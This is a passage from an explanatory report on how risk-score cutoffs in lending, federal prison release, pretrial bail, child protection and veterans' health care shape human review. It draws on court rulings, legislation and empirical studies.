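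Credit agencies could argue that this did not apply to them, because they only supply scores and lenders make the decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her, it told her the score and described its method in general terms. It kept the details secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

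The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score it could not explain, while the agency that could explain it would have no duty to.

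The test in the ruling is how much the score influences the decision, not how many files a person reviews. A bank clerk who opens every file but refuses nearly everyone with a poor score has therefore not really made the decision herself. A mortgage lender that investigates an applicant with a score of 619, and often approves her, has a stronger case that a person decided. The court set no percentage, so lenders between these extremes can't be sure whether their decisions count as made by a person.

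The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could then more easily justify automatic refusals without showing that human underwriting was impractical. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention afterwards. The existing wording applies unless the Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

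Britain has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction with permission for most automated decisions, subject to the safeguards described earlier, and kept tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it. If a British lender's underwriters almost never depart from the score, its decisions could therefore count as solely automated. The lender would then owe applicants the safeguards but would not normally have to stop making decisions this way.

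## What do pretrial release and early release from prison show?

American federal prisons use a cutoff much like the hospital's. Prisoners with low risk scores can leave early without special approval, while those with higher scores need the warden to approve it.

Under the First Step Act of 2018, many federal prisoners earn time credits by taking part in treatment, classes, work and other activities meant to reduce reoffending. They can use the credits to leave prison early, unless their offence rules them out. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *First Step Act Earned Time Credits* (2024) reports that 17,465 people who left federal custody in 2023 after using credits had earned 10.3 months on average.

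Whether a prisoner can use the credits depends mainly on PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. PATTERN predicts whether someone will be rearrested or return to federal custody within three years of release. It combines 15 factors, including age, criminal history, rule-breaking in prison and completed programmes, and places each prisoner at one of four risk levels.

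| PATTERN level | Share of assessed prisoners | Men who reoffend | Women who reoffend | Use of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 11.7% | 11% | 7% | No special approval |
| Low | 43.3% | 33% | 35% | No special approval |
| Medium | 19.0% | 61% | 58% | Warden must approve |
| High | 26.0% | 80% | 70% | Warden must approve |

The shares and rates come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026). The shares cover 141,209 prisoners at the end of 2024, including some who cannot earn credits. About 55% were in the automatic band, compared with the hospital's 3%.

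### What happens automatically

Software calculates the credits every month, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act of 2018* (2023). A prisoner earns 10 days for every 30 days of successful participation, and 5 more if PATTERN has rated him minimum or low risk at two assessments in a row. Over 720 days of successful participation, a medium-risk prisoner would earn 240 days, and one who qualified for the extra days throughout would earn 360. The score therefore affects how much credit prisoners earn as well as whether they can use it.

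A prisoner can use up to a year of credits to move early to supervised release, the period of community supervision that follows many federal sentences. Any remaining credits let him move early to a halfway house or home confinement, which the Bureau calls prerelease custody.

If a prisoner has kept a minimum or low rating through his last two assessments, the law requires the Bureau to apply his credits towards prerelease custody once they equal the time he has left to serve. The law lets the Bureau's director decide whether to grant early supervised release, but the Bureau's policy automatically applies credits towards it for prisoners who meet the policy's conditions.

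Staff still make decisions about prisoners in the automatic band. They check whether a prisoner's convictions rule him out, recommend programmes and record whether he takes part. A move to a halfway house also depends on beds and funding. But no official has to decide whether a particular low-risk prisoner is safe to release. Prisoners who have reached a low level but not yet kept it for two assessments are an exception, because they must ask the warden if they want to use their credits early.

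### Who sets the cut points

The Justice Department sets PATTERN's cut points, the scores that separate one risk level from the next. It uses different cut points for men and women (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2024) and separate scales for general and violent reoffending.

In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the cut points for general reoffending to reduce racial and ethnic disparities. The new cut points came into use that May with version 1.3 of PATTERN, which also corrected coding errors in the previous version. The Department of Justice reported in 2023 that the new cut points made more prisoners eligible for the law's benefits, but did not say how many.

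Suppose 50 prisoners score just above the line between low and medium risk, and wardens would approve one in ten of them. Five can then use their credits. If the department moves the line so that all 50 count as low risk, all 50 can use their credits, provided they meet the other conditions, and wardens have 50 fewer decisions to make. Someone at the top of the department has used judgement to free more prisoners, without any warden becoming more lenient.

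In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union calls the cut points a policy choice and objects to what PATTERN predicts. An arrest partly reflects where and whom the police choose to search, and many arrests never lead to a conviction. People on supervised release can also return to custody for breaking its conditions without committing a new crime.

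The new cut points did not remove the disparities. At the end of 2024, PATTERN rated 59% of Black prisoners medium or high risk, compared with 35% of white prisoners. Different reoffending rates might explain this gap, but the Department of Justice has found that the general scales overpredict reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. Some prisoners therefore need a warden's approval because the tool overstated their risk.

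### The warden exception

A medium- or high-risk prisoner can ask the warden to let him use his credits. Under the Bureau's rules, the warden can approve the request only if she finds that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk through programmes or activities, and is unlikely to reoffend.

The Bureau's policy adds several requirements. The prisoner must have gone at least three years without a disciplinary offence. If staff have assigned him any recommended residential programmes, he must have completed at least one within the past five years. He submits a request during a regular review, and his unit manager passes it to the warden with the staff's recommendation. The warden must normally consult the regional director before approving it.

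The same policy also lists people who are ordinarily "inappropriate" for this kind of early transfer, including anyone with a medium or high PATTERN level. But the exception exists for those same people, so a warden who follows the policy starts with a reason to refuse every one of them, whatever else is in the file.

It is unclear whether a warden's approval can give a high-risk prisoner early supervised release or only prerelease custody, which means a halfway house or home confinement. The Sentencing Commission says approval can lead to either. The Bureau's regulation mentions both when it describes the petition, but a later clause limits early supervised release to people whose last assessment was minimum or low risk. Read literally, that clause would limit an approved high-risk prisoner to prerelease custody.

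In practice, the medium and high levels are closer to the hospital's unprompted band than to a review band, even though the law names a person to decide. A prisoner has to start the process himself, so a warden may never consider the case of someone who does not know he can ask.

Prison staff tell some prisoners that they cannot use their credits. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, staff told a prisoner with a high rating that only people with low or minimum scores were "eligible to apply for the time credit". They added in the same reply that he could seek relief from his warden. In another U.S. District Court case, a prison official declared that a prisoner had "remained ineligible" to apply his credits because his rating had stayed at medium. That statement doesn't mention the exception.

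Charles Gatson, the prisoner in *Gatson v. Carter*, had earned 365 credits during a 15-year sentence for possessing a gun. The Bureau would not apply them because PATTERN rated him high risk, largely due to his long criminal record. He argued that he did not have enough time left to lower his rating. He had asked his unit's staff to apply the credits, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland could not tell whether he had also petitioned the warden. The court dismissed his case in November 2025, noting that he did not dispute the rating itself.

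### No published approval rate

There appears to be no published count of how many medium- and high-risk prisoners have petitioned a warden, or of how many petitions wardens have approved. The Sentencing Commission labels the two routes "Automatic" and "Warden Exception" in a diagram, but does not divide its figures between them. Its data cover 18,009 people who left custody in 2023 after using credits, so they omit prisoners whose petitions failed and who were still inside. Court cases can't provide the count either, because prisoners who win approval have little reason to sue.

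The Department of Justice's 2023 report suggests that some people with higher ratings did get out early. By 28 January 2023, 29,944 people had left custody early because of their credits, and 3,722 of them had since been rearrested or returned to custody. PATTERN had rated 306 of those 3,722 medium risk and 503 high risk.

If 61% of medium-risk people and 80% of high-risk people reoffend, those 809 reoffenders came from at least 1,100 people released early at the two levels. The true number should be higher, because those are three-year rates for men, and most of these people had probably been out for much less time. But the report does not record how they qualified. Wardens may have approved them, or they may have left under the procedures used before the Bureau adopted its current policy in November 2022. Another 1,595 of the reoffenders had no recorded risk level.

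*Federal Prisons* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, found that the Bureau lacks accurate data on prisoners' participation in programmes and on releases. A useful count would show how many people asked, how many requests staff passed on, how many the warden approved and how many of those people left early.

### What a low approval rate would prove

If the Bureau published its figures and they showed that wardens had approved 1 petition in 100, we would know that wardens seldom changed the outcome set by the score. Their refusals could still have been correct, because the score may be right about most of these people.

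The reoffending rates support some caution. Within three years, about 61 of 100 medium-risk men and 80 of 100 high-risk men will be rearrested or return to custody. On this measure, a warden who could see the future would approve the other 39 medium-risk men and 20 high-risk men, but real wardens have to judge which men those are.

A warden needs strong evidence to lower a medium-risk man's estimated chance of reoffending to 33%, the average for low-risk men. The evidence has to be about three times as common among medium-risk men who don't reoffend as among those who do. For a high-risk man, it has to be about eight times as common. PATTERN already counts good conduct and completed programmes, so the warden would need to know something else, such as that a prisoner has become seriously ill or has a job and a stable home waiting for him.

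However, the score does not measure everything the warden must decide. Over three years, about 21% of medium-risk men and 37% of high-risk men are rearrested for suspected violence. If "danger to society" mainly means violence, most men at both levels would turn out not to be dangerous. But they must also be unlikely to reoffend, and most would not meet that requirement if a minor arrest counts. How often a warden should approve therefore depends partly on which offences count, which cannot be determined from PATTERN.

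As with insurance appeals, the people who petition may differ from those who don't. A 1% approval rate would be much harder to defend if only the strongest candidates ask than if everyone does. If staff tell most prisoners that they are ineligible, wardens could approve a high share of the few petitions they receive and still have hardly any influence over early release.

As with Office A in the earlier loan example, the rate alone would not show whether wardens had read the files carefully. Records of the reasons for each refusal would help, and so would comparing approval rates for prisoners with the same score but very different circumstances.

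Some of the wardens' refusals could be checked later, unlike a lender's, because most refused prisoners eventually leave prison. If hardly any of them reoffended, that would suggest the wardens had been too strict. The test would be imperfect, since a prisoner released a year later is a year older and may have completed more programmes.

### Kentucky's default for defendants awaiting trial

After an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial and must put up money first. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still demand money or keep these defendants in jail, but had to give reasons. The default did not apply to high-risk defendants.

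Kentucky and the federal prisons therefore use defaults differently.

| Who | What happens by default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prisoners at minimum or low risk | The Bureau applies their credits | No special approval is needed |
| Federal prisoners at medium or high risk | The Bureau does not apply their credits | The warden, if the prisoner asks |
| Kentucky defendants at low or moderate risk | Release without money bail | A judge, who must give reasons |
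| Kentucky defendants at high risk | No default in favour of release | A judge decides |

Judges still decided every case under the 2011 law, so if it reduced their influence, it did so by changing what they decided.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases to compare judges' decisions and defendants' outcomes before and after the law took effect. Judges significantly changed the bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. One likely reason is that many of the people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway.

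Even these changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose with the extra releases. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends across the state's regions.

The 2011 law also changed other parts of Kentucky's criminal justice system, which may explain some of these results. But the fading suggests that a default doesn't permanently take decisions away from people. Kentucky's judges had to accept the default again in every new case, and over time they accepted it less often. The federal system doesn't need a warden's agreement for low-risk prisoners, so wardens have no comparable chance to weaken that default over time.

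### Blame as a reason to follow a default

A judge who releases a defendant may end up in the news if he commits a violent crime, but if she keeps him in jail, nobody will know whether he would have been harmless. The economist Alex Albright argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation makes release easier because the judge can say she followed the state's guidance if something goes wrong.

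This can change a decision without changing anyone's view of the defendant. Suppose a judge values a release at B, thinks there is a probability p of a serious and visible failure, and expects that failure to cost her C in blame. She releases the defendant if

B > p × C.

If B is 1 and C is 10, she releases people whose chance of failure is below 10%. If a recommendation reduces C to 7, she releases people whose chance is below about 14%, even though she has learned nothing new about them.

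Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, in which judges received a lenient recommendation in some cases but not in others, to help separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the score. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in relative terms, which would be a rise from 30 to 42 in every 100 cases, for example.

The estimate is compatible with the small overall effect Stevenson found, because it concerns cases near the cutoff, while she studied defendants across the state. A lenient bail decision also does not always change whether someone is released.

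The evidence that blame explains the increase is less direct, because nobody can observe how much blame a judge expects. Albright finds that the results are consistent with this explanation, but judges might also follow a recommendation because giving reasons takes effort, or because they think the legislature wants them to. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving all judges the same recommendation but publicising it in only some cases. If blame matters, judges should follow the recommendation more often when it is public.

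In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Part of this gap arose because judges in some counties changed their practice more than judges in others. Letting judges override the default therefore preserved their influence, but some defendants benefited less from the default than others. This finding does not show whether such overrides make outcomes better or worse.

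Kentucky's courts later allowed pretrial officers to release certain people charged with minor, non-violent offences under a set rule, without asking a judge. Judges could therefore no longer gradually return to requiring money bail at the first decision in these cases. In *No Money Bail, No Problem?*, Albright found that the programme led to more missed court dates but no detectable rise in new arrests. These results may not hold for defendants facing serious charges.

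If blame influences officials, it should push federal wardens towards refusal. When a low-risk prisoner is released, the law and the Bureau's policy protect the warden from blame, because no warden had to vouch for him. For a high-risk prisoner, the warden has to state that the prisoner is unlikely to reoffend, despite the score and the Bureau's own list of people who are ordinarily unsuitable. If the prisoner then commits a violent crime, the warden will be on record as having approved him. A warden could therefore refuse a prisoner while privately believing him to be safe.

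## Do people correct the score's mistakes when they are still asked?

Kentucky's judges often departed from the default, but it is unclear how often they were right. An institution that moves such cases into an automatic band loses corrections if most overrides fix the score's mistakes, but becomes more accurate if most introduce new ones. The most detailed evidence, from American child protection and bail hearings, is mixed.

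### A default that supervisors often set aside

Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, make more than 80 decisions a day about reports of possible harm to children. State law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse. For most other reports, which mainly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

Since August 2016 the screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It draws on county records about everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court cases and time in jail. The current version estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from the home within two years. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees a single result based on the highest score.

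The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) attaches two defaults to the score (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the software selects an investigation, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software selects no investigation. The county added this second default in late 2018, and staff can override it without a supervisor's approval. Other reports have no default.

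A person therefore considers every report, and the cutoff changes only how easy each answer is to give. The software originally labelled the top group "mandatory" investigations, which was misleading because staff could override the default. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed the default for 61% of these reports between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode it for the other 39%. An earlier study that the county cites put the override rate at about a quarter.

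The default still changed decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that before the tool existed, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have scored above the cutoff. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such reports. The share of all reports investigated stayed at around 45%, so the tool changed which families the county investigated more than how many.

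Some screeners told researchers they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Staff may therefore have overridden it mainly when they felt most strongly that it was wrong, and overrides based on weaker disagreements might have been less accurate.

### When the scores were wrong

A technical fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues test these overrides. For part of the tool's first year and a half, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the software could miss, for example, a family's history with child protection. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some of the wrong scores had put reports on the wrong side of the cutoff.

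| What staff saw | What the tool should have shown | Reports investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" investigation | All such reports, right or wrong | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | No such label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |

Staff were less likely to follow the default when the software had applied it by mistake, even though a supervisor had to approve the override. They handled mistakes better when the score was too low. Reports that belonged above the cutoff were about as likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when the fault had lowered the score by more than 12 points.

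The later investigations support the staff's judgement. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those the tool had scored too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators never see the score, so they weren't just agreeing with the tool.

But staff didn't correct all the mistakes. They still investigated 57% of the families the software had wrongly flagged, and the study can't show how many of those families they would have investigated without the flag. Among families below the top scores, staff didn't clearly adjust for scores that were too high.

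The result also does not show that staff recognised a fault. They had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. Relying partly on those sources would have led a screener to better decisions than following the faulty score, even if she thought the tool was working normally. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that she might have discovered the problem if the tool had displayed the facts behind its score, but that she might also have trusted those facts and stopped checking the original records.

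These screeners had also learned to assess reports before they had the tool. The researchers point out that a new employee who has always worked with a score may be less able to work without one.

### Did staff narrow the tool's racial gap?

Researchers have compared decisions made by staff using the tool with decisions made by the tool alone and by staff without it. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used corrected data from the county to compare staff using the tool with the tool alone.

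| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, hypothetically | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The hypothetical rule would require an investigation of every child the tool classes as high risk, about 58% of children, which is more than staff investigated. The additional investigations alone could widen the racial gap in percentage points, but the relative gap was also wider. Black children were 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and 16% more likely when staff made decisions using it.

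A smaller gap doesn't prove that staff made better decisions about individual children. Stapleton and colleagues originally found that the tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff who used it. With the corrected data, staff were 2 points ahead, and the researchers no longer think the data can show which is more accurate.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the tool-only comparison purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The racial gap in investigations had been 10.9 percentage points, and the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, most of which are subject to the default, the gap had been 9.2 points and fell by 6.0.

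On this evidence, the default reduced racial differences in staff decisions, while Stapleton and colleagues' figures suggest that staff narrowed the tool's own racial gap. Both can be true, and staff and the tool together could have a smaller gap than either would have had alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also measured how often staff missed serious cases, meaning reports they did not investigate although a child entered foster care within six months. The rate of these misses fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, mostly among high-scoring reports. In that group, staff also investigated more families whose children did not enter foster care. Some of those investigations may still have been worthwhile, if they led to useful help for the children at home.

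Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county. Their before-and-after comparison is also reliable only if nothing else changed the racial gaps. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated a later version in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), and warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of accompanying policy changes and the pandemic.

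### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from a large mid-Atlantic US city where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and did not release 12% of those it recommended releasing, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

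Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether these departures reduced pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, her decisions are compared with releasing the 80 who have the lowest scores. This stops a strict judge from looking skilled just because she detains more people.

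Nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose the judge detains 10 of those 80 low-scoring defendants and releases 10 people with higher scores instead. To know how the algorithm would have performed, the researchers need the misconduct rate for all 80, including the 10 she detained.

They estimated it from other judges' decisions. The court assigned cases almost at random, so judges saw similar defendants, but some judges released a larger share than others. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the low-scoring group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%. If the defendants released by the judge being assessed have a misconduct rate of 18%, she has done 2 points worse than the algorithm would have.

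The actual average misconduct rate was 2.4 points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, a 15% increase. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The estimate depends on extending the line correctly, since there may be no real judge who releases everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues tried several methods and got similar results. One method used only the most lenient judge and calculated a range of possible results for the defendants that judge had detained. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, which makes it less likely that judges were successfully preventing one of these at the expense of preventing another.

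The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

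The less accurate judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the next defendants they saw, including people at low risk. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released did not detectably fall. The more accurate judges showed no such pattern.

Extra information can therefore make decisions worse as well as better. The two groups had similar experience, politics and demographics, although the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would find it hard to identify the more accurate judges without an analysis like the researchers'.

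Public pressure does not seem to make up for a lack of skill. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual decisions.

### What the randomised trials add

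Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found results less favourable to algorithms in a randomised trial of another pretrial tool. A judge was given the algorithm's recommendations in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions to impose cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate.

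This seems to contradict the finding about nine in ten judges, but the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues adjust the cutoff until the algorithm releases as many people as the judge does, so they test how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and Imai evaluate a complete decision system by its correct and incorrect decisions. An algorithm can rank people well and still make many mistakes if its cutoff is badly placed. The tools, courts and judges also differed, so the cutoff may not fully explain the difference in results.

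*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in research on how different judges respond to advice.

Trials in child protection have been more encouraging. In *Better Together?* (2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe an experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, that gave workers access to an algorithm in a random subset of 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers had access than when they did not.

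The workers did more than copy the score. Grimon and Mills report that access to the score improved workers' scrutiny of other information. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that it freed workers to concentrate on other important features of the allegation. If so, the benefit came partly from human judgement, which would be lost if the software settled those reports alone.

The trial also found smaller racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, though *Better Together?* reports that these estimates are imprecise. Black children made up only about 4% of those involved with the county's child protection services.

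*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a similar result from a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see a risk score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The score made little difference for children at lower risk, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

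Both trials compare people who have a score with people who don't. They show that a score can improve human decisions, but neither tests whether the score alone would do better or worse than people using it. A worker could make much better decisions overall with the score and still make most of her mistakes when she departs from it.

### Does human oversight excuse a bad tool?

Ben Green argues that governments rely on human oversight of algorithms without checking that it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. When people can't, he argues, the requirement creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a person has the final say, and the agency and the seller can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

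The bail study shows how a court could satisfy a rule that requires a human decision even if its judges overrode the algorithm no better than at random. Defendants would get neither the algorithm's accuracy nor a useful check on its mistakes. The doctors in the hospital's care programme could also correct a biased score, but any correction they made was too small to detect.

The Allegheny evidence is the best reply to Green. Staff there caught mistakes without being told that anything was wrong, because they had information the faulty score had missed. They also had experience of making decisions without the score and were free to disagree with it. As in the trade-credit experiment, human discretion was useful where the score lacked information.

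Whether people correct a mistake also depends on what kind it is. In Allegheny, a screener could open records that contradicted the score. The hospital's score underrated one group of patients because it predicted the wrong thing, and a doctor would have needed to compare many patients to notice.

Even in Allegheny, where staff reduced the harm from the fault by correcting individual decisions, the software kept producing wrong scores. That supports Green's proposal to make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. But it doesn't support removing reviewers in the meantime, when they may be the only protection against a fault that nobody has found.

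### What the automatic band gives up

In an automatic band, nobody makes these corrections, and nobody makes the mistaken overrides either. Which loss matters more depends on how often the software is wrong, as well as on how good people are. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and s the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. Review improves accuracy only if

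c × e > s × (1 − e).

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases with an error rate of 5%. Reviewers would correct 40% of its 50 errors, which is 20 cases, but would wrongly change 4% of its 950 correct decisions, which is 38. Review would add 18 errors overall, even though these reviewers are ten times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. This can happen when software is nearly always right, because reviewers see far more correct decisions than errors.

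Now suppose a data fault raises the error rate to 30% and the reviewers behave as before. They correct 120 of 300 errors and wrongly change 28 of 700 correct decisions, so review reduces the total by 92 errors. Reviewers who slightly reduce accuracy in an ordinary month could be very valuable when the software fails. An institution that measures them only while the software works will underestimate what it loses by automating.

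The real studies don't report all three numbers, so they can't show whether automating decisions in a particular band would do more good than harm. In the bail study, automatic decisions would have reduced misconduct on average at the same release rate, but they would also have replaced the decisions of judges who did better than the algorithm. In Allegheny, staff investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. If software had closed those reports automatically, the county would have avoided some needless investigations but also closed reports about children whose risk the faulty score had understated.

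An institution also cannot assume that reviewers who correct mistakes in the middle of the score range would do so at the extremes. They may look less carefully when errors are rare, or find a very high score harder to reject. Reviewers can protect against a data fault only if they have another source of information. If Allegheny's screeners had seen only the tool's faulty inputs, a report that wrongly showed no family history would have looked safer to them too.

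## How can a cutoff be designed and audited so that human judgement keeps its reach?

Before it scores any case, an institution decides what the score predicts, which cases software may close, how staff can refer other cases for review, and what reviewers are told about why a case reached them. These choices determine much of what reviewers can correct. Once scoring begins, the institution needs records and audits to check whether people still decide as much as it intended.

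### What the score should predict

The first step is choosing what the score should predict, because reviewers who see one case at a time rarely notice a bad choice. At the American hospital, doctors' decisions had no detectable effect on the bias that came from predicting cost.

Some institutions train software to predict what their own staff would decide, as Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) does for some of its tools. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool can scan past applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. Past decisions are plentiful and quick to collect, but the software learns the officers' mistakes along with their good judgement. In a brief to Parliament, Bellissimo Law Group raised this concern about visitor visas, where earlier decisions may reflect racial bias. Training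 on past decisions also weakens later checks, because officers and software will agree when they share a mistake.

Predicting an event that matters in itself, such as an overdose, avoids this problem, but such events may be rare, take years to appear or go unrecorded. Before choosing which outcome to predict, an institution can train a model on each candidate and compare who would cross the cutoff, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital's data. This comparison takes an analyst's time but doesn't change anyone's treatment.

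### Which side to automate

Lonkar gives a rule for when a review is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that the automatic answer is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the answer is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the answer immediately costs (1 − q) × L on average, and reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review is therefore better only if

q < 1 − r − c/L.

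Suppose a benefits office spends £20 on each review, and 3% of reviewed decisions are still wrong. A wrong approval costs the office £500, while a wrong refusal costs the applicant £5,000. The office should let software approve a claim when approval is at least 93% likely to be correct, but refuse one only when refusal is at least 96.6% likely to be correct. The gap between these cutoffs widens as reviews get more expensive. Both cutoffs depend on reviewers being equally accurate at every score, which they may not be.

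In lending, for example, automatic approvals are also easier to check afterwards than automatic refusals. The drawback is that staff may come to expect a problem in every file they see, as with health insurers.

### A cutoff that requires people to look

A cutoff can select cases for human review without deciding them. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) uses one to make clinicians review patients they might otherwise overlook. Its software, STORM, estimates the risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event for every patient with an opioid prescription.

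*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes the review process. Clinicians look at the patient's risk factors on a dashboard, may consult state prescription records, and decide whether she needs further protection, such as a referral to a pain specialist or a prescription for naloxone, which reverses an overdose. They then record the review in a standard note.

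In March 2018 VHA required a team from several specialties to review everyone in the top 1% of scores, a predicted risk above 16.56%. It lowered the cutoff to cover the top 5%, a risk above 6.09%, at some of its 140 medical centres in February 2019 and at the rest that August. It chose the order at random and did not tell the centres.

The evaluation covered 44,042 patients who scored between the two cutoffs, and followed each for up to 127 days.

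| | Review not required | Review required | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 | |
| Had a recorded review | 4.2% | 29.8% | Odds 5.1 times as high |
| Had a serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | Not significant |
| Died from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | Odds 22% lower |

The lower cutoff increased coverage about sevenfold, although 70% of the patients it added still had no recorded review. It also strained clinicians' time at many centres, so teams may have given each patient less attention.

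The result on deaths is encouraging but uncertain. The raw death rates were almost the same, and the reduction appears only after adjusting for the month, the medical centre and patients' characteristics. This design requires some adjustment because centres switched at different times and death rates can change over time. The plausible range for the reduction in the odds of death is 6% to 35%. But the researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun, and their original outcomes, such as overdoses and falls, did not improve. The researchers suggest that reviews may have led clinicians to detect and record more of these events.

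The reduction also looks too large for the reviews alone to explain. If 67 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, 22% lower odds would mean about 14 fewer deaths. The lower cutoff added about 256 reviews per 1,000 patients. At the average death rate, about 17 of those patients would have died, so the reviews would have had to prevent 14 of those 17 deaths. Perhaps the teams reviewed the patients in most danger, or the dashboard's "very high" risk label changed patients' care even without a formal review. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate.

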